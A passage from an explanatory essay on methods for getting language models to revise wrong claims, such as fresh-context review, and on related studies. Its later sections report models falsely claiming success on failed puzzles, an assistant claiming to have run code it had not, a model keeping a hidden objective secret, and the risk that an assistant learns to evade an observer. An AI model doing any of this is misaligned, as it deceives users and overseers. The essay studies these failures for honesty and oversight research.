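Adding "Wait" requires control over the model's own turn, which many commercial services don't allow. Moving the claim into a user's message works with any of them.

The developer should also ask the model to quote anything it finds wrong, and then give the user a correction that mentions the original answer. For example, the software could add, "My earlier answer gave 96 for 5 × 16. That was wrong; the correct value is 80." Otherwise, the correction may stay in an internal check that the user never sees.

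Before relying on the method, a developer should test it on a few hundred of the model's own answers, both right and wrong, using the same request each time. Half of the runs would leave the answer in the model's turn, and the other half would put it in the user's message. A separate set of runs, in which the model attempts each question afresh, would show how many errors disappear regardless of whom the answer is attributed to.

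## Handing the claim to a reviewer with a fresh context

In a *fresh-context review*, a new instance receives the claim, perhaps with some supporting material, and checks it without seeing the first instance's reasoning or its earlier defences of the claim. This is the counterpart of bringing in a new decision-maker. Copying the claim into a user's message, by contrast, leaves the earlier reasoning and defences in the context.

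The studies of people give this method reasonable but disputed support. In the most detailed test on a model, one review in a fresh context was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not clearly better than a first review in that conversation.

### New decision-makers in organisations

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students divide money between two divisions of a company, the scenario that Barkett and colleagues later gave to o4-mini. Some students had chosen which division received an earlier investment, while others had inherited a predecessor's choice. Students gave the most money to the previously chosen division when they had made the choice themselves and it had turned out badly. If responsibility causes this, a successor should find it easier to stop funding a failing division.

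The two replications mentioned earlier disagree about responsibility. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* had 400 participants split $20 million. Those who had made the first investment gave the failing division $8.41 million on average, and those who had inherited it gave $6.99 million. But people also favoured their own choice when it had done well, giving it $11.49 million compared with $9.02 million for an inherited one. Responsibility therefore made people favour their earlier choices whether those had succeeded or failed, without the extra effect on failures that Staw had reported.

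The other replication, by Michał Białek and his co-authors in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility. They left out a step in which Staw's responsible students justified their first choice in writing, which could explain part of the difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* also lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and classes its outcome as mixed.

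Evidence from real organisations is more favourable. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both the money banks set aside for loan losses and the bad loans they wrote off. Losses did not predict turnover, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from banks replacing managers whose loans had failed. Dunegan also tested separating first and later decisions in a working organisation, and found conditional support for it.

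The bank data don't show that the new managers judged loans more accurately. A new manager can blame early write-offs on a predecessor and take credit when results improve, and so has a reason to write off even a loan that the borrower might have repaid.

People who take over a decision can also take on their predecessor's commitment to it. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students decided how to invest $10 million after another student, "BG", had backed a division that then did badly. Those told to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings gave that division $5.29 million on average, compared with $3.87 million from those told to stay objective. In another experiment, 33 economics students gave the failing division $5.45 million if they had just written about working with others, and $3.33 million if they had written about working alone.

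These samples were small. Every participant was a successor, so the experiments can't show whether a sympathetic successor is better than the person who made the original decision. But they do suggest that a reviewer should get the claim without the author's view of the problem.

Psychologists disagree about why a change of person helps. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that people who made the original decision persist with it because they usually prefer the option they chose. In their two experiments, successors who preferred that option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it, and responsibility for the decision had no effect beyond that of preference. If this also holds for models, a fresh instance with the same weights is a poor reviewer, because it would often have given the same answer.

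Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, did find a separate effect of responsibility. Participants played a poker-based card game for real money and repeatedly chose whether to bet again or drop out. They were more likely to continue after making the earlier bets themselves than after the computer had made them, even when the researchers accounted for their preferences. But participants who weren't responsible for the earlier bets were also more likely to drop out of hands worth playing. A model reviewing a claim it has no stake in could likewise be too quick to retract it, even when the claim is correct.

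A planned change of decision-maker can affect the first decision. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which subordinates understated the initial costs of a project more when a different superior would later decide whether to continue it. A developer can avoid any similar effect on a model by not telling the first instance about the review.

### How earlier mistakes affect later answers

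The human explanations involve self-justification and preference. For a model, a simpler reason to use a fresh context is that mistakes in the old conversation can cause more mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a model's previous turns in a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The paper calls this *self-conditioning* and distinguishes it from the accuracy lost to a long context alone. Larger models handled long contexts better but were still vulnerable to self-conditioning. This finding applies to models without reasoning.

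*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA-D, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time. The researchers had picked the wrong answers at random, so the models weren't just making mistakes they tended to make anyway. The models also became more confident once an answer was in the context, even a wrong one.

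Spotting the mistake doesn't always remove its influence. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The researchers looked only at cases where the model had explicitly judged the draft incorrect. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than when they solved the puzzle directly, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

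A fresh context removes the conversation's earlier mistakes, but the reviewer still has to read the claim. If the claim is wrong, it may lead the reviewer towards the same error, as the wrong drafts did. A developer can avoid this only by giving the new instance the question without the claim and then comparing the two answers.

### What to pass to the reviewer

In a fresh-context review, the developer extracts the claim or document, decides what else the reviewer needs, writes the instructions, and returns the findings to whoever will act on them.

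The developer should copy the claim word for word, because a summary written by the first instance can leave out the mistake or present the claim more cautiously than the original did. In a long document, numbered lines help the reviewer identify a passage.

The next step involves a trade-off, because the material that could mislead the reviewer is often the same material it needs.

| The reviewer receives | What this removes | What the reviewer may lack |
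|---|---|---|
| The question only | The claim and all arguments for it | The text in which the mistake occurs |
| The claim or document only | The user's instructions, the reasoning and the earlier mistakes | Requirements that the user stated, and reasons for unusual choices |
| The document and the task | The reasoning and the discussion | Changes that the user agreed to later |
| The document and its sources | The first instance's account of what the sources contain | The task, and any sources that the first instance overlooked |
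| The document and the reasoning | The rest of the conversation | A chance to form a view before reading the case for the claim |

Suppose a user asks for a walking route through a city for someone in a wheelchair, and the model suggests a route with a flight of steps. A reviewer that receives only the route may find nothing wrong with it. If the developer also includes the task, the reviewer can spot the problem. But the task itself can contain a mistake. If the user had asked for a route past a museum that closed years ago, the model and the reviewer might both assume it is still open. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer only the requirements ("no steps, under two kilometres") and leaving out the user's beliefs and preferences about the answer.

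Sources are usually safe to include because they give the reviewer something to check the claim against. Since the first instance may have chosen sources that favour its claim, a reviewer with a search tool should also look for other sources.

The first instance's reasoning is the riskiest thing to add to the reviewer's context. It can reveal a faulty step, but it may also persuade the reviewer of a false claim, as the forceful arguments for false answers did in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment. One compromise is to have the reviewer record its own conclusion first, and show it the reasoning only if the two instances disagree.

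The instructions should tell the reviewer what to look for without implying that the document is wrong. A developer could write: "Check this document. It may or may not contain mistakes. For each mistake, quote the passage and give the evidence against it. If you find none, reply 'No problems found'."

### Cross-Context Review

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this kind of review on 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical guides and ten presentation scripts. Each document contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The five were a factual error, an inconsistency, a poor fit with the document's intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an important omission. For example, a program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day.

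Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the documents under four conditions:

- **Self-review:** the model reviewed the document in the session that had produced it.
- **Second self-review:** the model reviewed it again in that session, with its first review visible.
- **Fresh review with the task:** a new instance received the document and the prompt that had led to it.
- **Cross-Context Review:** a new instance received only the document and the instructions for the review.

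Song ran each condition three times on every document, for a total of 360 reviews. A scoring program compared each finding with the planted errors by location, wording and error type, and counted it as true if it matched one closely enough.

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that are true, and *recall* is the share of the errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer can get high precision by reporting only the most obvious error, or high recall by objecting to everything. The *F1 score* combines the two so that neither strategy does well:

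F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer reports four problems in a document with five errors, and two of the four are real, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is about 44%. The table shows Song's averages per document.

| Condition | Findings | True findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Context Review | 4.5 | 1.4 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
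| Self-review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh review with the task | 4.3 | 1.1 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

When Song averaged the runs, only the advantage of Cross-Context Review over the second self-review remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about four times in 1,000. The difference between Cross-Context Review and the fresh review with the task narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057), and the difference from a single self-review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

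The first version of the paper based its tests on the first run, in which Cross-Context Review beat all three alternatives, and stated that the ranking was the same in every run. Version 2 corrects this stronger claim, which the results of the separate runs do not support.

| F1 score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Context Review | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Self-review | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded |
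| Fresh review with the task | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second self-review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Cross-Context Review's score fell 13.5 points between the first and third runs, although the documents and instructions were the same. That drop is almost twice the gap between the best and worst conditions in the overall averages. In the third run, even the second self-review did about as well as Cross-Context Review. A difference of a few points between review methods is therefore hard to trust unless the whole test is repeated several times.

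Song excluded the third run of the self-review because its records were unreliable. The Claude session that coordinated the experiment had copied the findings into result files without keeping the reviewers' original output. For this run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song could not confirm that they came from a review. Including the run would have made the comparisons with self-review and with the fresh review with the task significant (p = 0.043 for each). The comparison with the second self-review gives p = 0.004 either way. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified rather than known to be clean.

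Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviewers in the original sessions wrote in Korean and the fresh reviewers wrote in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh reviewers. But the scoring program compared the wording of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, which would disadvantage English findings. The two effects could cancel out, or either could be larger. Language can't explain why the fresh reviewers with only the document scored higher than those that also had the task, because both groups wrote in English.

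Even the most reliable result has more than one explanation. An instance that can see its first review may avoid repeating the findings in it, which would lower the second review's score without making it useless. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next, so we can't tell from the data whether this happened. A more practical comparison would be to follow one self-review with either a second self-review or a fresh one, and count all the errors found in each pair of reviews.

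The experiment also used only one model. Every document contained errors, so the experiment can't show how many problems a fresh reviewer would report in a document that had none. That number matters as much as recall to a developer deciding whether to review everything a model writes.

The results give little guidance on whether to include the task. The reviewer that knew the task found 9% of the errors involving a poor fit with the intended setting, which knowing the task might have helped it spot. The reviewer that had only the document found 13%, and a self-review with the full conversation found 18%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and all three figures are low.

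Song estimates that a fresh-context review takes only about 5,000 tokens, whereas a session that produces a document often takes more than 50,000. A developer who wants a second review has some reason to run it in a new session, but the experiment doesn't show that a new session is better for someone planning only one review.

### Deciding which findings to accept

Cross-Context Review had the highest precision of the four conditions, but fewer than a third of its findings were correct. An average run across the 30 documents produced about 135 findings, of which 42 matched a planted error. The reviewers also missed about 108 of the 150 planted errors, so a short list of findings doesn't mean that a document is sound.

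Some of the 93 may have been real problems, because the scoring program counted a finding as true only if it matched a planted error. But a developer can't assume they were. If most were mistaken, a model that accepted every finding would make more than two unnecessary changes for each useful one. Accepting everything would then help overall only if an unnecessary change did less than 45% as much harm as a useful one did good (1.4 / 3.1 ≈ 0.45).

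The best check depends on the finding.

| Finding | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The program counts Saturdays as working days." | Run it on a week that includes a Saturday. |
| "The wrong company gets credit for this standard." | Look up the standard's official documentation. |
| "These two paragraphs contradict each other." | Quote both passages and have a second reviewer compare them. |
| "A beginner could misunderstand this." | Ask a beginner, or leave the decision to the user. |

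Tests are the most reliable option when they exist, because they provide the kind of outside feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found models could use. Suppose a test confirms 90% of real problems and 10% of mistaken ones. Of the 135 findings, it would accept about 38 real ones and 9 mistaken ones, so about 80% of the accepted findings would be right, up from 31% before the test.

**Sources** can settle questions that a reviewer can't answer from the document alone. Song's own paper is an example. Song used Cross-Context Review on the draft, and the first fresh session found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that didn't match the tables. A later session focused on the references and found ten more problems. Seven of the 15 references had invented co-authors or wrong initials, and three works cited in the text were missing from the list.

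The published first version still attributed two figures to *Self-Correction Bench* that do not appear there. Song found this later by comparing every citation with its source. The figures sounded plausible, which is all a fresh reviewer could have judged without the source. For factual claims, a developer should therefore give the reviewer the sources and ask it to quote the sentence that supports or contradicts the claim.

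**A second blind reviewer** is useful when there is no test or source to check a finding against. The simpler of the two ways to use one is to have another fresh instance review the whole document, then accept only the problems that both reviewers report. This removes many mistaken findings but also loses most of the real ones. If each reviewer independently found 27.1% of 150 errors, they would have only about 11 (7.3%) in common. The real number would probably be higher, because both reviewers are more likely to catch obvious errors. Keeping every finding from either reviewer would catch about 70 errors, but the developer would have to check roughly twice as many findings as with one reviewer.

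The other way is to give the second reviewer a single finding and the passage it concerns, and ask whether the finding is correct. Judging a specific finding is easier than searching a document for errors. The second reviewer should not see who raised the finding or how serious the first reviewer thought it was. The prompt could read: "Someone has suggested that this passage contains the following problem. The suggestion may be right or wrong. Give the evidence on each side, then decide." Mixing in a few invented findings would show how readily the second reviewer accepts false ones.

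The instance that wrote the document is a poor choice to make the final decision. It may defend its text. It may also give in to the reviewer, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models put too much weight on advice that contradicts them. If the developer asks it to decide anyway, they should present the reviewer's findings as suggestions that may be wrong and include the evidence for each.

### Choosing a different model as the reviewer

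A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the weights don't contain. Tsui's small models missed most of the errors they had actually made, even when those errors were presented as a user's. This fits the finding by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that people who take over a decision they would have made themselves are no more willing to abandon it than the person who made it.

A reviewer from another company's model family has different training, so it should repeat fewer of the first model's errors. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers. If a fresh instance of the same model repeats 80% of them, it will disagree with the other 60. If a different model repeats only 50%, it will disagree with 150. These figures are invented, and the real difference may be smaller because model families share much of their training data and many misconceptions.

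A different model isn't automatically a better reviewer. A weaker one will also dispute more correct claims, and each dispute could lead to a false retraction. A developer can compare the candidates on a few hundred claims already known to be true or false, counting the errors each one catches and the correct claims it disputes.

### Returning the findings

A fresh reviewer can correct a claim, but it can't explicitly admit to an error, because it never made the claim. The developer should therefore send the correction back to the original conversation and identify the earlier claim in it, as with a relabelled claim.

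However, it is better not to continue the work there, because the wrong claim is still in that context. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that it can keep doing damage even after the model has recognised it as wrong. For any further work, the developer can start another session with the corrected document, the user's requirements and the sources, but without the model's earlier replies. The list of requirements has to include anything the user agreed to in those replies, since the new instance will have no other record of it.

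## Why a method that works on people may fail on a model

Psychologists designed each of the four methods to counter a particular cause of stubbornness in people. A model may lack that cause and hold on to a wrong claim for some other reason. The human method could then fail, or it could work for a different reason, one that calls for a different design. For example, a bank that wants to stop a loan officer from defending a bad loan needs a second officer. But if a model defends a wrong claim only because its context contains misleading text, a developer can delete the text.

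### Four causes and their possible counterparts

| Method | Cause in people | Possible counterpart in a model | What we would see if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | They neglect alternatives | Knowledge in the weights that the first answer left out | Objections would correct no more errors than a neutral request to review |
| Unknown audience | They worry about their reputation | A habit, learned in training, of writing what evaluators reward | Mentioning reviewers would add nothing to a request for reasons |
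| Devil's advocate | They go along with the group | A tendency to adopt an answer because several others give it | Extra peers would count only as far as they added evidence |
| New decision-maker | They justify their own choices | Extra weight on text that the model itself produced | The model would treat its own claim like a stranger's |

Neglecting alternatives is the human error with the most convincing counterpart in language models. In Hills's demonstrations, ChatGPT left out failed replications that it could describe when he asked a follow-up question. But the models in *DERELAB* usually recognised a contrary fact and still kept their conclusion. Asking such a model for more objections is unlikely to help, so a developer should ask it what follows from the contrary fact it has already recognised.

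Concern for reputation is harder to reproduce in a model, because a reviewer's low opinion doesn't affect a model that has finished training. Evaluators' judgments do shape the weights during training, however, so when its context mentions evaluators, a model could have learned to write more carefully or, just as plausibly, to write text that only looks careful.

**Group pressure** has a counterpart in models, but its strength varies by model. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) measured what share of a model's peers had to disagree with it before it changed its opinion on a topic such as green energy. The threshold was above 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and between 40% and 50% for GPT-4o-mini. Following a majority can be sensible, because several independent opinions are better evidence than one. To distinguish pressure from reasonable use of evidence, an experimenter could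 tell the model that all its peers had copied their answer from the same source. If four copies still moved it much more than one, that would look like pressure, or at least like a failure to discount repetition.

A devil's advocate also makes it easier for people with unspoken doubts to speak up. When model instances answer separately before any discussion, their answers already record their doubts, so a developer can get this benefit without appointing an advocate.

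*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* tests **self-justification** directly. When a model could see its own first answer, it changed its mind much less often than when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment but told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could easily be chance.

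The reluctance therefore depended on whether the model took the answer to be its own. That fits self-justification, though Khullar and colleagues found that statements about who wrote a piece of code hardly affected models' ratings of it. But self-justification, as psychologists use the term, involves a wish to have chosen well, which is more than giving extra weight to one's own answer.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

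Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. They often relieve it by changing a belief. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous, then finds fault with the evidence or thinks of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

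Experimenters can produce the effect by having people write an essay for a position they oppose. The writers tend to view that position more favourably afterwards, mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay. People who were ordered to write it can blame the order, so they have no conflict between the essay and their own views to resolve.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), including Banaji, had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution. After each essay, they announced an unrelated task, told the model to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. The ratings still moved towards the essay's position by about one standard deviation in each direction.

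The second experiment, with 900 trials, varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. Half of the prompts told GPT-4o which essay to write. The others said it could choose freely, but also that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the average rating moved from the matching control group's average.

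| | Told which essay to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in favour of Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Essay against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Lehr and colleagues treat the larger shift in the right-hand column as a sign of something like human dissonance, and even of a rudimentary "selfhood". To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice.

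But the left-hand column matters more for anyone trying to get a model to revise a claim. About three quarters of the gap between the two kinds of essay appeared when GPT-4o had no choice, a condition in which people typically change little. Lehr and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this part, a "context window effect" in which praise for Putin in the context makes further praise more likely.

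Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that this kind of explanation is enough. They repeated the first experiment three times, with either GPT-4o writing the essay or the user supplying it. The ratings followed the essay in every version, even when the user had supplied all of the text and the model could hardly have needed to justify it.

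Their experiments did not vary the choice instruction, so they do not explain the right-hand column. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt can have large effects on a model's output for no humanlike reason, and "you may freely choose" is one such change. A test would need several wordings of each instruction, including polite orders and curt offers of a choice, to see whether the effect depends on being offered a choice or on the phrasing. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as a person. They maintain that GPT-4o only mimics dissonance, and report new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence.

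Both explanations give a developer reason to remove the essay from the context, but only self-justification implies that presenting the essay as the user's should prevent the shift. A shift still occurred in the reruns. This is a tentative reason to prefer a fresh context to a new label when a long argument for the wrong claim has built up in the conversation. It is tentative because the experiments used one model and one politician, and opinions about Putin are not right or wrong in the way factual claims are.

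### Five psychological methods with much the same effect

If a human method improves a model's answers, the psychology behind the method hasn't necessarily carried over. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for caution, because it tried five methods at once. All five come from research on how people can break habits of prejudice, and the paper turned each into a three-step procedure.

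| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Spots the stereotype, explains what is wrong with it, replaces it |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Spots the stereotype, imagines someone who defies it, adds detail |
| Individuation | Attends to the individual, gathers personal details, adjusts the judgment |
| Perspective taking | Adopts the person's viewpoint, simulates their experience, uses it in the response |
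| Positive contact | Recalls a good experience with a member of the group, describes it, draws a lesson |

In the version closest to revision, the model answered a question, then received the question, its answer and one of the procedures, and was asked to revise the answer to remove bias. The researchers tested this on two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B, using five sets of questions about stereotypes. They also trained the models on worked examples. On every model, revision with and without this training had the two best average ranks, ahead of eleven existing debiasing methods. At best, revision reduced the average bias score to 2%, where 0 is unbiased, with 90% accuracy on separate reasoning questions. Training on examples about gender alone also reduced other biases, by up to 14.8%.

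Raj and colleagues compared the five procedures on Llama-3.1-8B and found that they differed little from one another relative to the gap between any of them and the unmodified model. Positive contact was among the best. In people, this method relies on meeting members of another group, which can reduce anxiety and build empathy. A language model has had no such meetings, so the training examples include invented ones, such as "I recall a time I worked with a non-binary colleague". Contact itself therefore can't explain why the procedure worked on the model.

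The procedures share other features that could explain the gain. They all have the model write several sentences against a stereotype before it answers again, and all end with a request to remove bias. Raj and colleagues credit the "cognitive framing as a whole". A placebo with three steps of similar length but no psychological content, followed by the same request, would test that idea. If the placebo worked as well, a developer could skip the psychology and use the shortest prompt that works.

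The result may also be weak evidence about factual errors. With a stereotype, the direction of the correction is known in advance, so an instruction to "remove the bias" also specifies how the answer should change. No such instruction exists for a date or a letter count, because the answer could be wrong in any direction or already correct. Revision left accuracy on the reasoning questions roughly unchanged, which is encouraging because reviews in other studies often lowered it. But accuracy would also stay the same if the model corrected some answers and wrongly retracted an equal number.

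### Copies with the same errors

Appointing a devil's advocate or a new decision-maker is supposed to help because a second person will know or notice something different, but two instances of a model with the same weights tend to fail on the same questions.

If each instance is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the chance that a second instance is wrong when the first one is wrong is

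p + ρ(1 − p)

If two instances of a model each have an error rate of 30% and their errors are uncorrelated, the second would be wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be wrong in 79% of them. Adding more instances then helps little. For averages, n opinions with the same correlation ρ between each pair are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.7 five instances are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of instances is equivalent to more than about 1.4.

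In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, a single instance of GPT-4o was right about 75% of the time, and a vote among five instances was only about one point more accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

A fresh instance is still useful for slips that vary from one run to the next, such as GPT-5's count of the letters in "blueberry". A developer can check whether a claim varies by asking the question ten times in separate contexts. If the answers differ, another instance or a vote may help. If all ten agree, an eleventh will add almost no information, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the developer needs a test, a source or a different model to check it.

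### Self-criticism detached from the answer

When a colleague says "I was wrong", we usually infer that they have changed their mind and will act differently. A model can produce the same sentence without any such change. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their procedures altered how a model processes social cues or only improved its output scores.

The clearest evidence comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and a program can check exactly whether an attempt failed. The starting model already tended to report its failures. They then trained it further with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle, and measured how often it still acknowledged a failed attempt.

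In 20 runs of this training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34.0% and 49.0%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. In one follow-up, the runs used the same random seed and data and differed only in tiny rounding differences from how the computer split up the arithmetic. The share of failures admitted still ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In the 20 main runs, between 9% and 28% of failed attempts ended with the model falsely claiming success rather than just stopping.

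When Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break where the learned report would normally begin, the models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect did not make the admissions any more consistent, although it should have helped if the models admitted failure because they had recognised it. Supplying the opening words of a report had a larger effect. In this format, admission depended heavily on a layout cue, which nobody would expect of a person deciding whether to admit a mistake. Other tasks and formats had different weak points, so a developer can't assume that a paragraph break will help in general.

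The same training produced just as much variation in a harmless phrase. When "Thanks for the question" appeared in the training examples with no rule about when to use it, its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So admitting failure seems to have been unstable because the reward left it unspecified, not because of anything special about that behaviour.

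These results come from small models on one kind of puzzle, although admission rates also varied widely in a 32-billion-parameter model that was instructed in its prompt to report failures. Solving rates also varied more in that model, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Acting out the human studies

Models' training data very likely includes textbook accounts of experiments on belief perseverance, dissonance and escalation. A model given a similar set-up could reproduce the published result because that is how such texts usually continue. Lehr and colleagues describe their choice instruction as typical of human dissonance experiments, so this could explain their result. Similarly, a model given a debiasing prompt, such as an instruction to consider the opposite, may write a more balanced paragraph because one usually follows such a prompt, without the exercise affecting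 its answer.

Models can follow a psychological theory when someone spells it out. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) turned three theories of attitude change into decision procedures for simulated people and tested those people in versions of three classic experiments. In one of the original experiments, participants did a boring task and then had to recommend it to someone else. The simulated people with a built-in theory could change their attitudes as the theory predicts, but a "minimal" one without a theory did not in any condition.

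The minimal version is also evidence that models don't automatically act out famous studies. So is Barkett and colleagues' test of o4-mini, in which the model moved money away from the failing division in a scenario closely based on Staw's experiment. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models standard tasks from cognitive psychology, and the wrong answers often differed from the ones people give. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests that a method may also fail simply because it targets a mistake the model doesn't make.

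An experimenter could test whether a model is acting out the result described in the prompt by changing what the prompt claims about the research. One version would state that people who consider the opposite usually become less sure of their first answer, and another that they usually become more sure. If the model's revisions matched whichever claim it was given, the method would be working as an instruction about how to respond.

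### Training models to report their errors

All of these obstacles affect prompts, which have to work with the habits a model learned in training. Training can reward the desired behaviour directly, and is arguably the closest thing to real accountability a model can have, because the judgment then affects its weights. Tsui's work on reasoning examples and Jhaveri and colleagues' work on looking for exceptions show that training can make models more likely to check themselves. Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves.

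OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a separate channel for reporting misbehaviour and rewards what it reports there. This addresses the gap that Feng and colleagues found, where the model was rewarded for solving a puzzle but not for reporting failures. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) objects that such methods teach only one kind of report, chosen in advance.

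In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that training a model to admit its mistakes can also make it more honest in situations the training examples don't cover. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. Including right answers kept the model from learning to say "no" every time. Training GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples also taught it to give some false answers, so the method isn't suitable for a finished product.

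The researchers then gave the trained model instructions, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep them secret. When questioned, it almost always admitted having a hidden objective. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives was 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which denied having one. False admissions stayed at 0–1%. But here too, the model carried out the secret instructions as often as before.

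In that test, the model's context contained the truth, so the model only had to report it honestly. A model that gives a wrong date by mistake has no such record to check. Honesty training can make it more likely to disclose an error it can recognise, but does not supply the missing fact.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds a new role, the "observer", to the chat format of Qwen3.6-27B, so that reports about the assistant come from a separate role. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can read the conversation, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers trained it to predict the assistant's behaviour and to explain replies the assistant had already given, using questions whose answers they could check. In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code that it had not run. When a user asked about this, the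 assistant repeated the claim, while the observer identified it as false.

The table shows how well several methods detected sycophancy, fabricated claims and other unwanted behaviour, averaged over five evaluations. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant reporting on itself | 0.877 |
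| General training in honesty | 0.864 |
| A different model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer scored modestly higher than the assistant trained to report on itself. This fits the evidence on relabelling, since the two were meant to differ only in whether the model describes its own behaviour or someone else's. Sharing weights with the assistant helped here, although it is a handicap when reviewing facts. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, presumably because they lacked access to the computation behind the assistant's replies. The training also affected the assistant, since asking it directly scored 0.892 afterwards, up from 0.776, but the results can't establish whether it had become more honest or just easier to read.

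These scores come from one model answering without a chain of reasoning, and the dataset on cheating in coding tasks had only 40 examples. The scores measure how well the observer ranks behaviour, not how often it would tell a user about an error. The researchers also advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

Trained habits can weaken when a developer retrains the model for another purpose. Feng and colleagues made reporting much more consistent between runs by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on attempts that failed but were correctly formatted. The penalty lowered the number of puzzles that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved, but slightly raised it for a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who updates a model should measure its admissions again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.
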